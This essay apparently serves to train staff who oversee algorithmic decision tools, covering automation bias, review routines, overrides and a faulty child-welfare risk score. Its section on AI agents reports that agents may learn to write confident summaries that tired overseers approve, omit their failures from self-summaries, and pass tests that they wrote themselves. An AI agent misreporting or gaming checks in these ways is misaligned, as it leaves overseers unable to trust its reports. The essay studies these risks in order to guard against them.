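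A delay can also change how much people trust a system, regardless of its accuracy. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that people trusted slow predictions less when they came from an algorithm, but not when they came from a human. It explains that people think predictions are hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they see effort as a sign of quality only in a human. Yet in an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, 240 participants rated identical AI answers more highly when they arrived after nine or 20 seconds than after two. The tasks were different, which may explain the conflicting results. An office that slowed its software down to make caseworkers think could instead make them trust it more, or less, without good reason.

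The message about processing the image was also untrue. That may be acceptable in a 15-minute experiment, but it would be hard to defend to staff who use the software every day. The benefits office could avoid this by telling caseworkers that the software's figure appears once they have entered their own.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on professionals. Their 28 participants, almost all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system that was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the rest.

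The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but a wrong AI estimate sometimes led an expert to abandon a correct answer. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. Experts abandoned correct answers in this way in 19 of 280 assessments with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in both.

The countdown made people rely on the AI more. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it completely, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. Errors in the reversed cases were also larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The increase in reliance is statistically significant, but the difference in error size comes from only 19 widely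 varying cases in each condition, so it could easily be due to chance.

The two counts of 19 are equal, but time could still change how often experts reverse a correct answer by a few percentage points without the study detecting it. The AI may not have caused some of the reversals, since experts' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal and the study had no group that repeated the task without the AI after two weeks. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure in a laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown. Still, the result gives employers little reason to expect that a few more seconds per image will stop experts from giving up correct answers.

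### Questions for the person deciding

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, presented at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, classify the questions that could make people reflect on a system's recommendation. They start from Socratic questioning, which teachers use to make students clarify an idea and examine its assumptions, reasons, implications and alternatives. For a caseworker with a flagged claim, such questions might include:

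- What does the software count as income?
- Does the flag assume that she worked all year?
- Which record shows the income, and whose record is it?
- What happens to her if the office suspends the payment?
- What else could explain the difference?

Fischer and colleagues discussed their classification with two medical and three educational researchers but did not test it on people making decisions. They cite medical research in which reflection improved the accuracy of diagnoses, and reviews in which it worked better than checklists or feedback. The evidence involving machine recommendations is more limited. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and others, people judged the logic of an explanation better when it was phrased as a question. For example, they would read "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" instead of a statement that the patient had flu because of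 a headache. People can judge that logic correctly without knowing whether the patient has flu.

In another 2023 study, by Cabitza and others, physicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy barely improved, but they valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions. Questions may need to direct people to evidence they have not yet seen, because thinking harder about the evidence on the screen can make them more confident without changing their answer.

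### A routine, and one claim

The benefits office could combine judging first with a search for contrary evidence in a routine of five steps:

1. Read the claimant's documents, and write down the income they show and where it comes from.
2. Open the software's figure and recommendation, and note any difference.
3. Write down one thing that would be true if the software were wrong, and one that would be true if you were wrong.
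4. Consult a record that the software did not use and that could settle the matter, and write down what it shows.
5. Decide whether the finding is right, then whether the recommendation is proportionate, and record the fact that decided it.

The office has to change the screen before caseworkers can follow the first step. It can hide the score, the income figure and the recommendation until a caseworker has entered her own figure. She will still know that the software flagged the claim, because every claim in the queue was flagged. The office could make this less certain by mixing in the unflagged claims it samples.

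Suppose a caseworker opens a claim from Ana, who cleans rooms at a seaside hotel and declared no income for November. Her file contains six payslips of €1,600 each, the last for September. The caseworker writes "November: nothing, last payslip September" and then opens the software's result, which puts Ana's November income at €800 and recommends suspending her payment.

The €800 may be an average of Ana's summer earnings, which would mean the software is wrong, or she may have found a winter job that she didn't mention to the caseworker. The caseworker can test the first explanation by adding up Ana's six payslips of €1,600, which come to €9,600, and dividing by twelve. The result is €800, which explains the figure but doesn't rule out a winter job. So she phones the hotel, which confirms that Ana's contract ended in September. She also asks Ana for her November bank statement and extends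 the ten-day deadline while she waits for it.

The statement shows no wages, so the caseworker clears the flag and records that Ana's contract had ended and no other employer had paid her. If the statement had shown €300 from a restaurant, the software would have been right that Ana misreported her income but wrong about the amount. The caseworker would then have upheld the finding at €300 and considered whether it justified stopping Ana's rent money. Without the second half of step three, she might have stopped after the calculation, satisfied that the software was wrong. Her notes help prevent a different mistake, looking at a record without taking it in, as some of Manzey's students did.

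A trainer could teach the routine by working through one claim aloud, including a wrong first guess, and then having caseworkers use it on the practice set. They will probably find the third step hardest. Beginners may write "the software made a mistake", which doesn't help them work out where to look, so the trainer can keep asking what evidence that mistake would leave in the file.

Nobody has tested this routine. The people in the meal experiment who answered first were required to, so their results do not show that staff trained to answer first would still do so when busy. Skitka's instruction to verify, which students could ignore, had no significant effect. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which measures at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching people about pitfalls did. It therefore makes sense to build the first two steps into the screen and spend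 the course on the third and fourth, which depend on knowing the work.

### What fits into 420 minutes

A good routine is useless if operators don't have time to follow it. Suppose a reviewer at a bank spends seven hours a day checking software that recommends blocking or releasing payments. With 60 cases a day, she has seven minutes for each, enough for a short version of the routine if she can open the records with one click. With 300 cases, she has 84 seconds. If she needs a minute to open each case and record her decision, this fivefold increase in cases cuts her time to think about each one from six minutes to 24 seconds, a fifteenth of what she had.

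Reviewing all 300 cases in full would take 2,100 minutes and require five reviewers. If the bank employs only one, it has to choose which cases she reviews in full.

| The reviewer's day | Cases with a full review of seven minutes | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cases | 60 | There are none |
| 300 cases, with equal time for each | 0 | She spends 84 seconds on each of the 300 |
| 300 cases, opening every one | 20 | She opens and closes 280, with no time to think |
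| 300 cases, reviewing only some | 60 | Nobody looks at 240 |

The last plan is the most honest and probably the most useful. The reviewer could spend 50 of her 60 reviews on cases where a mistake would do the most harm or be hardest to undo, such as large transfers the bank cannot recall or a block on somebody's rent. She should draw the other ten at random from the remaining 250 cases, including payments the software released without flagging them.

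Suppose the software is wrong in 30 of the 300 cases, and the 50 riskiest cases include 14 of those errors. The remaining 250 cases contain 16 errors, and her random ten will on average include fewer than one. Even if she catches every error in the cases she reviews, about 15 wrong recommendations take effect each day. Over 20 working days, however, her 200 random reviews should turn up about 13 errors. The bank could then estimate that the software is wrong in roughly 6% of the cases outside the riskiest 50, with a plausible range of about 3% to 11%, and use that estimate to decide whether to hire another reviewer.

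It also has to record the 240 unreviewed cases as automatic decisions. If her name appeared on all 300, she would be responsible for decisions she never saw. The calculation leaves out rest breaks. Five minutes off in every hour would cut her working time to 385 minutes and her full reviews to 55.

### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own actions along the way, such as searching records, editing files or sending messages. Overseeing an agent is harder than reviewing a single output because one task can produce dozens of actions, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents' chains of actions become long and complex.

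Suppose the benefits office replaces its software with an agent that takes 40 steps on each flagged claim, from matching records to drafting a letter and suspending the payment. If every step needed approval, the 900 claims would generate 36,000 requests a month. The six caseworkers have 600 hours between them, or one minute per request. Worse, many steps would look reasonable on their own. If the agent picks the tax record of someone with the same name at step three, the remaining 37 steps may follow correctly from the wrong person's income.

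Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, or "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who keep granting agents' repeated requests for permission stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also have to follow the agent's plans, reasoning and use of other software, which appear faster than they can read. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill they need to judge it.

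If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. The next overseer would then have even less reason to look closely.

This is a position paper with no experiment. It draws on research into older automation, early studies of AI users' thinking and accounts by people who use agents, so its claim about long-term damage to people who oversee agents is a reasonable prediction that still needs testing. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That explains why adapting may be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

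*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) offers some direct evidence from interviews with 17 software developers who used agents at work, most of them several times a week. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and interviews cannot show how many errors these shortcuts let through. But the paper cites other research in which agents' code passed its tests and still did not work. If the agent also wrote the tests, passing them is not independent evidence that the code works, just as a tax record does not independently confirm a fraud score based on it.

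Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to reserve attention for the decisions that need it. With action gating, the agent must stop for explicit verification before a consequential step. With batch review, it completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. Gating is better suited to actions that can't be undone, because batch review comes too late for them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that emergency stops and rollbacks may be ineffective once an agent has taken an irreversible action.

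In the benefits office, the agent could gather records and draft letters without asking, but stop before sending a letter or suspending a payment. The caseworker would then see the whole claim at once, with the matched tax record at the top. This would replace 36,000 requests with 900 decisions. Each decision would still take about an hour, so the office would remain 300 hours short. The office would also lose some of the speed it bought the agent for, a drawback that *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges.

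Caseworkers can adapt the routine for this kind of work. Before the agent starts, they can write down which records it should use and what it must not change, instead of recording a decision before they see a recommendation. They can then compare these notes with the log of what the agent did. They should use the log rather than the agent's summary of its own work, which can leave out its failures. Mitchell and colleagues also propose short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For a suspension, the answer might be that the tax record belongs to the claimant, which the caseworker can check against a date of birth. The question should appear only at those moments, because people would soon learn to click past one that came with every step.

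The Singapore document recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That is sensible for steps the office can reverse, provided the office has checked the agent's results against independent evidence. A long record of approvals is not enough, because caseworkers may have approved the agent's work only because they were tired.

Besides changes to the screen, remedies include giving overseers breaks, sharing long tasks in shifts and alternating between work with and without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend teaching people to notice when their attention is slipping. But overseers may be least able to notice this when it matters most, so scheduled breaks are safer than breaks on request. Each caseworker could keep up their skills by assessing two claims a week without the agent. If these claims come from the queue, this should add little work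 for the office, because they need a proper check anyway.

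## Teaching operators to override, flag and escalate

A caseworker who finds that a fraud flag is wrong still has to get the result changed. Clearing the flag protects one claimant this month but doesn't correct the faulty record that caused it, so the software may flag the same person again. Operators therefore need to know what each way of contesting a result changes and who must respond when they use it.

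In the framework by Alfrink and others, operators have interactive controls, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation or a human review. Developers also build in safeguards that limit what a system can do by itself, and outsiders such as regulators can examine documents about the system as a whole. Operators need more than the controls, because a caseworker may want an explanation or a second opinion herself, and she may also handle claimants' requests for review. The framework says that a reviewer must have the power to change the earlier decision.

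### Six ways to challenge a system

Correcting an input lets the system produce a new output. The operator sends the request for a correction to whoever keeps the record, which may be her own office, a tax authority or an employer. She has to know which inputs the system uses and which she may edit. She must also resist adjusting a record to get the score she wants. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff little information about the model behind their risk score because the tool's designers and administrators feared such manipulation. A course can teach operators to correct an input only if they would do so regardless of how the correction affects the score.

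Overriding an output replaces the system's result in a single case without changing the system. Some operators can do this on their own. Others need a supervisor's approval, and they have to know what reason the supervisor will want and how long approval takes. In the benefits office, an override still unsigned after ten working days would come too late to prevent a suspension.

An operator can ask the software for an explanation, if it can display its reasons, or ask the vendor. Asking doesn't change the case, but the answer can show the operator where to look. A specific question such as "Which employer reported this wage, and for which month?" gives the caseworker something to check, so it is more useful than "How does the model work?", which will rarely settle a claim.

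A second review, usually by a colleague or a senior specialist, helps when the evidence is mixed or the operator lacks the authority to decide. The operator has to know how to hand over the evidence without her own conclusion, because a reviewer who reads the conclusion first may simply agree with it. Even then, two people may not provide two independent checks, since Skitka's student pairs missed as many events as students working alone.

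An operator who flags a pattern is asking someone to investigate an error that may affect many cases. The flag should go to a person who can search across all of those cases and make the vendor respond. The operator needs to keep case numbers and describe what the cases have in common, since "it keeps getting wages wrong" gives the vendor little information to investigate.

Stopping the system affects everybody, including the people it serves well. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, but a caseworker has to ask the head of the office to turn off the benefits software. Both need to know what will happen once the system is off. The caseworker, for example, needs to know whether payments will continue and what will happen to claims already in the queue. It may be enough to stop one function, such as automatic suspension, while the office decides what to do about the whole system.

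### A drill, and one claim

Operators can practise these choices as a drill:

1. Notice the conflict, and write down both sides of it.
2. Gather evidence that the system did not use.
3. Choose the tool. Protect the person whose case is open, then deal with the cause.
4. Record a reason that someone else can test.
5. Follow up the answer.

Suppose a caseworker opens a claim from Tomas, who reported in June that he had lost his job at a parcel depot. The software gives the claim a score of 91, puts his July wages at €1,500 and recommends suspending his payment. His file contains a dismissal letter dated 31 May. She writes that, according to the letter, his job ended on 31 May, but the software lists wages from the depot in July.

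The letter came from Tomas and the wage figure came from the employer record that the software used, so she needs other evidence. She extends the deadline, phones the depot's payroll office and asks Tomas for his bank statements. The statements show no wages after May. The payroll clerk confirms this and says the depot changed its payroll firm in June and has not filed any wage data since.

The caseworker clears the flag, which resolves Tomas's case. Then she searches the office's shared record of cleared flags and finds two more claims this month from people who had left the same depot. An override would not fix the cause, and she cannot edit the employer record. The trouble seems to come from one employer, so she flags the pattern rather than asking for the whole system to be stopped.

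Before sending anything, she has to write down her reason for the override. The table compares four that she might give.

| Recorded reason | Whether a reviewer could test it |
|---|---|
| "The software is unreliable." | No, because it would fit any claim |
| "The claimant seems honest." | No, and it may reflect the caseworker's prejudices |
| "There is a dismissal letter on file." | Partly, but the letter came from the claimant |
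| "Depot payroll confirmed that his last wage was for May, and his bank statements show none since." | Yes, by phoning the depot and reading the statements |

She sends the head of the office the three case numbers and asks whether the software repeats an employer's last reported wage when no new data arrives. She also asks the head to hold off on any suspension that depends on wages from this depot, because the oldest such claim reaches its deadline in four days.

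Two days later, the head forwards the vendor's reply that the software had matched all three people to the correct records. This is true, but nobody had questioned the matching. The caseworker sends the question back. The next day, the vendor confirms that the software carries an old wage forward for up to six months, and identifies another 14 open claims with wages from the depot. The vendor agrees to display the date of the last report beside each wage. The head extends the deadline on all 14 claims.

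When the caseworkers check these claims, they find that 11 people had left the depot and three were still working there without having declared it, so clearing all 14 at once would have been a mistake. The six caseworkers have about two of these claims each, so without the shared record each might have taken the error for a one-off.

A trainer can run this exercise by playing the vendor and giving the evasive reply first. Trainees then decide whether it answers their question. In another round, the trainer could give no reply, to see who notices and takes the matter to someone more senior before the deadline.

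### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County let researchers study how operators use an override in real work. Hotline staff there decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible child abuse or neglect for investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records, that estimates the risk of events such as the child's removal from home. When the removal score is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and only a supervisor can decide not to investigate. For the first year and a half, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so some scores were too high or too low.

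De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Staff screened in 66% of reports that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at compensating for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated reports that staff screened in led to services for the family after investigation, compared with 15% of the others in that band, which suggests that these were good decisions. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only in the top band.

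Staff may not have recognised the errors. They had the phone call and the original records, which still contained the right information. Someone who ignored the score and judged from those sources would also have made decisions that fitted the corrected score better than the displayed one. But staff did not ignore the score altogether. After the tool was introduced, they screened in 71% of reports whose corrected score called for the mandatory label, up from 58% before, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%. Whether staff detected errors or relied on their own reading of the case, independent evidence protected some children from the fault.

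The test was also fairly easy, since most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. The 57% is not an error rate, because a family with a lower score may still need an investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They ask whether people hired later would do as well, and suggest the answer could show whether those people need training in using other sources. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, about five years after the tool's introduction, four of the nine call screeners they interviewed had never done the job without it.

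Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed these nine screeners and four supervisors to find out why they disagreed with the score. One score seemed high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another was low because the model had no information about a visiting relative whose behaviour worried the caller. Screeners also discounted scores that had risen because feuding parents kept reporting each other. A supervisor could check the first two reasons fairly easily, but the third depends more on the screener's judgment of the callers' motives.

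Some objections are too general to justify a particular override. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match it. These criticisms may be correct, but they would apply to nearly every family, so caseworkers cannot use them to tell which scores are wrong. If a caseworker ignores a high score that is right, a child at real risk may go without an investigation.

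### When a correction takes effort

Agreeing with a system usually takes less work than disagreeing. In the benefits office, agreeing takes no work because of the ten-day default, while clearing a flag takes an hour's checking and a written reason. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a much smaller difference in effort, in the 2,784-participant experiment that the International AI Safety Report cites.

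The participants were online workers who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Each participant judged ten figures as correct or incorrect, and a random half of the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they chose "incorrect". The analysis covers the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

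People who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures and missed more of the wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, which the paper's abstract does not mention. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared in an analysis that allowed for age, attitudes and other factors. The extra work seems to have discouraged both needless and justified objections. Someone with only a vague suspicion may drop it if they can't find a better figure to enter, which is sometimes the right decision.

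The requirement would probably do better on overall accuracy with a system that is usually right, since there would be more correct output to protect from needless changes. An employer may still reject it if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction. The system's error rate also complicates the finding that people with less favourable views of AI were more accurate. More than half of the seven figures were wrong, which gave suspicious people an advantage.

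In the annotation experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference to people's behaviour. Nor did it matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. In Berlin, a false diagnosis at the start made students more careful, but those students found out that the aid had failed. The annotation experiment does not seem to have included feedback, so many participants may not have realised that the first three figures were wrong.

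Knowledge of the task mattered more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the emissions-counting rules to spot. Making it easier to object would not help people who do not recognize the error.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another supply corrections. The benefits office could instead require caseworkers to enter one fact and its source whether they uphold a flag or clear it, so that agreeing and disagreeing take similar effort. At a minute per claim, this would take 15 hours a month for the whole queue. The office would also have to remove the ten-day default, or doing nothing would remain the easiest way to agree.

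Overrides can also damage an operator's standing with managers, as Poland's client advisers knew. Requiring approval need not have that effect. Although supervisors in Allegheny County had to document their reasons, staff screened out about a third of the reports that carried the mandatory label, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) puts the figure at 21.0%, using a longer period and different exclusions. On either count, supervisors were willing to approve overrides. Trainees' own managers should tell them, preferably with examples, that a well-supported override will not count against them, even if it proves wrong.

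### Flags that nobody answers

The Allegheny fault lasted a year and a half even though staff decisions partly compensated for it. Each override dealt with only one report, so the next family's score could be just as wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that this might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. Someone comparing the overrides might also have found the fault, for example by noticing that staff kept citing past cases that the score had apparently missed.

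Staff could get the tool changed when someone with authority listened to them. In 2018 the county added the type of allegation to the model because workers wanted it considered. Smaller questions could go unanswered for years. One screener asked a visiting researcher which data the score used, hoping an outsider might know.

Hirsch and others wanted users of their psychotherapy software to be able to record disagreements, which developers could then compare. This comparison is particularly important for therapists, because a manager may dismiss a therapist's complaint about her own low score as self-interested. If 30 therapists dispute the same kind of score, the manager has a better reason to suspect the software. Hirsch and others also proposed letting users add context that the system lacks, which is useful when users cannot override it. These principles come from designing one system,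 so they do not show how often a recorded disagreement leads to a correction.

An operator who gets no answer to her flags will probably stop reporting. Training can teach her to address a flag to a named person, ask a specific question and set a date for escalating it. The organisation has to appoint that person and a deputy to cover holidays. It should also tell staff what happened to each flag, including those it rejected, because an operator whose flag was mistaken needs to know why before she sends another.

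### Overrides that bring in prejudice

Staff who can override a system can correct its bias, but they can also add their own. In Allegheny County, discretion seems to have reduced a racial gap in screening. Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. That policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who had the score screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of nine points. Before the tool existed, the gap was 11.3 points.

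Staff narrowed the racial gap by overriding the score in both directions. Of the Black children whose reports reached them, they screened out about 22% whom the score alone would have sent for investigation and screened in about 13% whom it would have left out. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because children in one group may need help more often. The algorithm was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, but Cheng and colleagues found that staff were trying to achieve something different.

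Judges in Kentucky seem to have had the opposite effect. In a 2019 study by Albright, which both Allegheny teams cite, the racial gap in bail decisions widened after judges started receiving risk scores. Judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendants were Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely.

Operators can introduce prejudice through the same contextual judgment that makes them useful. A hotline screener who suspects that a caller has misunderstood another culture's way of raising children may be correcting the caller's prejudice or applying a stereotype of her own. A reason that someone else can check helps distinguish the two, but only if she looks equally hard for such reasons in every family's case. If a benefits officer phones the employer only for claimants she likes and accepts the software's output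 for the rest, each of her overrides may be justified even though the overall result is unfair.

An office can only detect this by comparing, across groups, both the flags that caseworkers overrode and those they upheld. Equal override rates are not the right target, because the software may make more mistakes about one group than another. A better check is to draw a random sample of upheld and cleared flags from each group, remove the names and the first caseworker's decision, and have someone else assess the evidence. Trainers can use the disagreements in the next course.

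### What the training has shown so far

Staff in Allegheny County used their powers with very little instruction. They remembered brief training in how to run the tool and view the score, but few remembered learning which data it used or how it weighted them. They taught themselves by betting on what a score would be and discussing the surprises. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records changed the score. They became fairly good at predicting scores, but the tool still often surprised them.

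*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes work with these staff to design training materials, before there were results to report. None of the Allegheny studies above, nor the annotation experiment, taught operators to override, flag or escalate and then measured whether they did it better. Kawakami and others tested practice at the screening task in a later experiment, *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023). Such practice is relevant to the first half of the drill, deciding when to disagree with a score, but it would not show whether people can learn to choose between an override and a flag, or to notice that a vendor has answered a different question.

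## Deliberating when a system underperforms

The vendor in Tomas's case admitted the fault and agreed to change the display, so the office could keep using the software. Other faults are harder to deal with, because software may make the same mistake about hundreds of people, or work as designed and still treat people unlawfully. Operators can't settle whether an office should keep using such software by clearing flags one at a time. People with the power to stop the software have to meet and decide, and operators need to know how to get that meeting held and what evidence to bring.

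### When doubts about cases become doubts about the system

Every useful system makes some mistakes, so an organisation should decide in advance how many are too many. Suppose a second city buys fraud software from a vendor who promises that no more than 20% of its flags will be wrong. Each month, caseworkers fully check 50 flags drawn at random, and the office calls a meeting if at least 16 are wrong. If exactly 20% of all flags are wrong, chance will cause a needless meeting about once in 32 months. If 30% are wrong, the office has a 43% chance of calling a meeting in any one month and an 82% chance of calling one within three months. Lowering the threshold to 14 would raise the monthly chance to 67%, but if only 20% of flags were wrong, the office would hold a needless meeting about one month in nine.

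Some doubts should lead to a meeting without anyone counting cases first. Several wrong flags with the same cause suggest that there are more, and an acceptable average can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. A credible argument that the method is unlawful affects every case, even if only one claimant has made it. The *Report* (2023) of Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials.

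The meeting should include caseworkers who checked the claims, an analyst who doesn't work for the vendor, a lawyer, someone who speaks for claimants, and a manager who can suspend the software that day. The vendor should answer questions but have no vote, because it has a financial interest in the result. Members need error counts from a random sample, broken down by group, and an account of what happened to the people affected. Complaints can help identify causes, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate, because many people never complain.

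Members also have to know what would replace the software. A hospital that switches off an aid for detecting tumours may miss more of them than before, so its staff should compare the aid with the alternative, not with a perfect system. A temporary suspension should need less evidence than a permanent one if the alternative is safe. For the second city, that could mean continuing all payments while caseworkers check the flags by hand.

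People may not challenge a system even when it is designed to let them. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), which draws partly on its authors' work alongside developers of police software in Germany, argues that research has concentrated on technical features and neglected the habits of organisations. It calls for a culture that welcomes challenges, outside oversight, and a real possibility of rejecting a system altogether. A meeting where people can only choose between improvements excludes that last option.

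### Past decisions, and the duty to suspend

Switching software off doesn't settle what should happen to the decisions people have already made with it. If the software misread one claimant's payslips, the office has one decision to correct, but if the office had no legal power to use the method, every decision based on it is in doubt, including those that happened to be right. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, reports that Australia's government eventually cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on the scheme's calculation and undertook to repay the money it had collected through it. Some debtors had probably been overpaid, but the unlawful calculation could not establish by how much.

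Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to consider that using a system as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, which can include a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Like Article 26(2), Article 26(5) will apply to software for benefits decisions from December 2027, with the same exceptions for older systems.

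It is not obvious when wrong fraud flags count as a risk in this sense. The Act takes its definition from EU product law, which requires the potential harm to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. A vendor could argue that it is acceptable for 30% of flags to be wrong because caseworkers are supposed to check them. That argument is much weaker if the software stops people's rent money before anyone has checked. But the duty to suspend use of the system covers risks that arise from using it as instructed. If the vendor's instructions require human review and the office added the automatic stop, a literal reader might conclude that the duty does not apply, although the tenants are no better off.

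The paragraph doesn't require the office to tell claimants about the problem. Other law, including national rules on administrative decisions, largely determines whether claimants have a right to know and whether the office must reopen their cases without being asked. The lawyer should bring those rules to the meeting, because caseworkers cannot be expected to know them.

"Without undue delay" is also open to interpretation. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* cites Kaminski and Urban's distinction between contestation rules, which fix details such as deadlines, and contestation standards, which leave the details to later decision-makers. They were writing about people's right to challenge decisions, but an office could apply the same idea to its own duties. For example, it could require the head to contact the authority within one working day of a finding of risk, and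 name a deputy to do so if the head is away. A caseworker can learn and follow such a rule. The legal duty falls on the office, but much of what it knows about the software's mistakes will come from her.

### Who bears the errors, and who is to blame

An average error rate counts all errors equally. A three-week suspension may only annoy a tenant with savings, while a tenant without savings may fall behind on the rent. If wrong flags fall mostly on people with irregular work, who often have less savings, the group that suffers most from each error also receives the most errors. Participants in the meeting therefore need to discuss how the errors affect people as well as how many there are.

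The office will probably also ask who is to blame, and the easiest person to blame is the caseworker whose name is on the suspension letter. She then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, protecting the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in TechDispatch). If the office disciplines her but keeps the ten-day default, the next claimant will be no safer.

Devitt (2022) sets out conditions for morally blaming soldiers who work with AI, and these also apply to office work. A person must have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Someone who was poorly informed is not to blame unless she kept herself from finding out. Distinguishing weak from strong automation bias then helps to tell failures apart.

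Suppose three caseworkers each uphold a wrong flag on a seasonal worker's claim. The first has an hour for the claim but never opens the payslips. This is weak automation bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues compare to negligence. The second opens the payslips, sees that the claimant had no work in November, and upholds the flag anyway because the software is usually right. This is strong automation bias. The third has four minutes and no access to the payslips. She shows neither kind, because she couldn't check the evidence, and the blame lies with whoever arranged her work.

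Jovchevski and colleagues consider the second caseworker's error especially troubling. Organisations keep a person in the process to weigh the reasons for and against each decision. The fact that the software is usually right is a reason to trust it, but it does not give the claimant a reason why she in particular should lose her rent money. They argue that such an error is morally worse than the same error by a machine openly given the decision, because the claimant was promised a human judgment that nobody made.

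One objection is that deferring to a system can be rational for people who doubt their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this where a system is far more reliable than people and its output is hard to verify. They reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The software rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer gives way, although he knows that its data underrepresent people with such incomes and so has a specific reason to trust it less in this case. The example is convincing for operators who know about a relevant weakness, but less so for those who don't. Jovchevski and colleagues also rest part of their case on the decision turning out to be wrong, which invites blaming the officer in hindsight, when it would be fairer to judge him by what he knew at the time.

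Some evidence suggests that people override their own judgment to follow AI advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others in which participants used another player's record to judge whether that player would cooperate in a game. Among participants who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 44% of those advised to cooperate by what they believed was an AI did so, compared with 6% of the comparison group. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

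Excusing operators from all responsibility would also be a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise work by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they knew beforehand that they would have to account for their overall performance or accuracy. Being accountable for a different part of the task did not help, and Skitka's briefings on automation bias had not reduced omission errors. The finding supports telling caseworkers in advance that they must be able to explain their decisions, but not blaming them afterwards for claims they had no time to check.

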